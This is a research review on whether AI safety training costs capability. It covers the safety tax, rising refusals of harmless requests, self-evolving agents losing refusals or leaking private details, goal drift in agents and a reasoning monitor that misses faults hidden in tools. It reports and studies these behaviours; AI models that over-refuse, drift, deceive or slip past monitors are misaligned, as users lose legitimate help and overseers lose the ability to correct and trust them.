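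Harmful behaviour increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour. The exception was disinformation in the Llama model's posts, which fell from 7.8% to 5.5% even though the posts became slightly more popular. People also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 56% of 925 comparisons, so the gains were not just an artefact of the simulation. El and Zou show that training for success can make a model less honest. However, most of the increases in harmful behaviour were small in absolute terms, and the experiment didn't measure growth in general ability.

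Competition may also protect users from some misaligned models. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) describes a doctor who consults AIs from several drug companies, each biased towards its own product. If the biases cancel out, the doctor can do as well as with one perfectly aligned adviser. But products built on the same open model may share its biases, which would then not cancel out. This protection also depends on users being able to compare advice, so it is little help against a developer that keeps its best AI to itself.

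### The price of safety training

Most measurements concern a narrower loss, the ability a model loses when its developer trains it to refuse harmful requests. Researchers call this the safety tax or alignment tax. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured it in a 32-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason at length. They trained it on 1,000 safety examples and tested it on mathematics and science before and after. One set of examples included long reasoning, and the other paired a short, fixed thought with an immediate refusal.

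| Version of the model | Average accuracy on three tests | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before it learned to reason at length | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After it learned to reason at length | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With safety examples that include long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| With short, immediate refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Reasoning training made the model more capable and less safe, and safety training partly reversed both changes. The safest version scored lower on the tests than the model had before reasoning training. If safety training normally reduced capability this much, a developer who neglected safety would have a large advantage.

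But the loss of accuracy varied with the method. The long examples lowered another model's accuracy on the science test by only one percentage point, though they also did less to make it safe. Huang and colleagues suggest that these examples reduced accuracy less because they came from a closely related model. The short refusals may have reduced it so much because they taught the models to stop thinking early. If so, the loss came from a flaw in the training examples, and making a model safe doesn't require it.

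Later work supports this more hopeful reading. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the safety tax as the fall in a model's average reasoning score, or zero if the score rises. At each step of training, their method calculates a gradient for safety, *g*ₛ, and another for reasoning, *g*ᵣ. These show how to adjust the weights to improve each. If the two conflict, meaning that *g*ₛ · *g*ᵣ is negative, the method replaces the safety gradient with

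*g*ₛ − (*g*ₛ · *g*ᵣ / |*g*ᵣ|²) *g*ᵣ

This method removes the part of the safety adjustment that would make reasoning worse and keeps the rest. In a model with seven billion parameters, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average on tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge fell only from 65.5 to 64.8. With five other methods, that average fell to between 60.0 and 63.5. In a model twice as large, it rose slightly, from 73.4 to 73.8. The largest model, with 671 billion parameters, fell from 86.6 to 85.3 on a test of general knowledge.

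These results probably understate how much capability a developer gives up in a race by being careful. Sun and colleagues trained on mathematics and coding problems alongside the safety examples, and a careless developer could train on the same problems without the safety examples. The careful developer's model should be compared with that model, rather than with the model before any further training.

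Safety training also made the model refuse more harmless requests, an effect that reasoning tests don't measure. The refusal rate for requests that merely looked dangerous rose from 4.7% to 47.7%. Extra training against needless refusals lowered it to 22.3%, a rate that would still annoy many customers.

Other methods may reduce capability less. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding examples of well-aligned AI to a model's initial training text has only a marginal effect on its general ability. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the capability loss from alignment training as partly recoverable, and sometimes as a gain.

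Comparisons between finished models also don't show that making a model safer greatly reduces its capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of only −0.16 between capability and misalignment across 40 models, so the more capable ones were, if anything, slightly better aligned. Models of similar ability from different developers differed in safety. This is weak evidence about the tradeoff, because a rich developer can be ahead in both, but it suggests that developers can be safer without falling far behind.

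### Whether aims drift as agents learn

A model that refuses harmful requests at release can still lose its aims as it changes. Several experiments have tested this with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps and are increasingly able to learn from their own experience.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent work on real software problems for three rounds and keep notes on the strategies that had worked. The agent refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests before it had any notes and 54.4% with them, although its weights had not changed. The researchers also tested two smaller models every ten steps for 200 steps as the models trained themselves on problems they had generated. Safety declined gradually throughout, which suggests that the losses can build up.

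To show that a developer gains by loosening an AI's goals, an experiment has to measure ability and safety together. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) measured both in simulated personal assistants that could revise their own instructions, memory or tools, and compared each with a copy that couldn't change. Across 720 later tests, the self-revising assistants completed 47.2% of tasks and the fixed ones 35.7%. But the self-revising assistants failed on safety in 43.9% of tests, for example by sharing private details that the task didn't require, while the fixed ones had no safety failures.

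The zero is partly due to Das and colleagues searching for tasks on which the fixed assistant was safe and the self-revising one was not. Across all 3,435 attempts by each kind of assistant during the search, the self-revising ones failed 32% of the time and the fixed ones 24%. This smaller difference is a better estimate of how much self-revision raised the risk.

Even so, the fact that these assistants became more capable and less safe together doesn't show that becoming less safe made them more capable. Every test had a safe solution, and Das and colleagues conclude that self-improvement need not make an assistant less safe. In one of the nine combinations of model and type of revision, the assistant completed fewer tasks after revising its tools and still became less safe.

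A check may also interfere fairly little with safe work. Das and colleagues built a monitor that read one model's reasoning for signs of trouble. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It did much worse when the fault was inside a tool the model had written, because the reasoning could then look harmless.

Newer models are better at keeping to a goal they are given. *Technical Report* (Arike and colleagues, 2025) introduced a simulated stock-trading task and found that every agent tested tended to drift from its goal under pressure over long periods. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the task with more recent models. Each model's goal was to maximise profit, while messages within the simulation urged it to cut emissions instead. The older GPT-4o-mini drifted, but all the newer models kept to the goal almost perfectly for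 30 steps.

Many of the models tested did worse when they took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted from its goal. Some continued its mistakes, and others recognised the right goal but failed to correct the investments they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted the drift. Self-improvement could have the same problem, because each version works from earlier versions' records and code, and a stronger successor may not correct its predecessor's drift.

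### When drift makes an AI worse

Goal stability may be a large part of capability. An agent with a 1% chance at each step of permanently losing track of its goal would finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time. If the chance were 0.1%, it would finish 90% of the time. An agent that loses track of its goal becomes less useful as tasks get longer, so developers who give AI longer tasks have a commercial reason to fix the problem.

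Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, found a case where drift made models worse at their work. They trained a small model to use a coding tool on hard mathematics problems, then let it learn from rounds of easy problems that it could solve more efficiently without the tool. After five rounds, one trained version's use of the tool on hard problems had fallen from 57% to 17%, and its accuracy on them from 59% to 45%. The original model, which had not been trained to use the tool, fell only from 55% to 50%. The feedback rewarded skipping the tool even though this hurt accuracy on hard problems, so a developer that prevented the drift would have had the better model.

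Tool use is a habit, not a final goal, so this experiment doesn't settle the matter. An AI can also finish every task its customers set while its broader aims drift from what its developer intended. Customers would notice an agent that forgot its instructions halfway through, but they might not notice one that had become slightly more willing to deceive third parties. The market therefore rewards some kinds of goal stability much more than others.

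Menon and colleagues also point out that agents that hold firmly to a goal may be harder to correct and better able to carry out a long deception. Developers need AIs that keep the right goals and still accept correction, which is harder to achieve than stable goals alone.

### A measurement that would decide it

None of these experiments measures the trade-off directly. Studies of the safety tax compare a model before and after one round of training, so they measure a one-time loss of capability. Studies of drift mostly compare an agent that learns with one that doesn't. A developer in a race would be choosing between letting an AI improve freely and letting it improve under checks, because it would never choose an agent that can't learn.

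A decisive experiment would develop several lines of AI from the same model, with the same data and compute. Half of the lines would keep any update that raised their scores. The others would keep such an update only if it also passed checks showing that their aims had not changed, and the time and compute for these checks would come out of their budget. After each generation, researchers would test ability on new tasks and aims in situations that the checks had not covered.

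If the careful lines fell behind by a constant amount, it would matter little. If they fell further behind with each generation, the disadvantage would compound as in the selection example, at a rate set by the difference in growth rates. The mathematics experiment suggests that the careful lines could also pull ahead.

Parts of this method already exist. *SAHOO* (2026) tracks drift over cycles of self-improvement and proposes a Capability Alignment Ratio to weigh gains in ability against losses of alignment. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) tracks an artificial preference for owls through ten generations of a small model, in three separate lineages.

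A small difference would be hard to detect. Lines growing at 10% and 8% a month would differ by only 12% after six months, and luck in training could easily hide that, so researchers would need many lines or a long experiment. They would also need long tasks, because an agent that finishes in a few steps has little time to drift.
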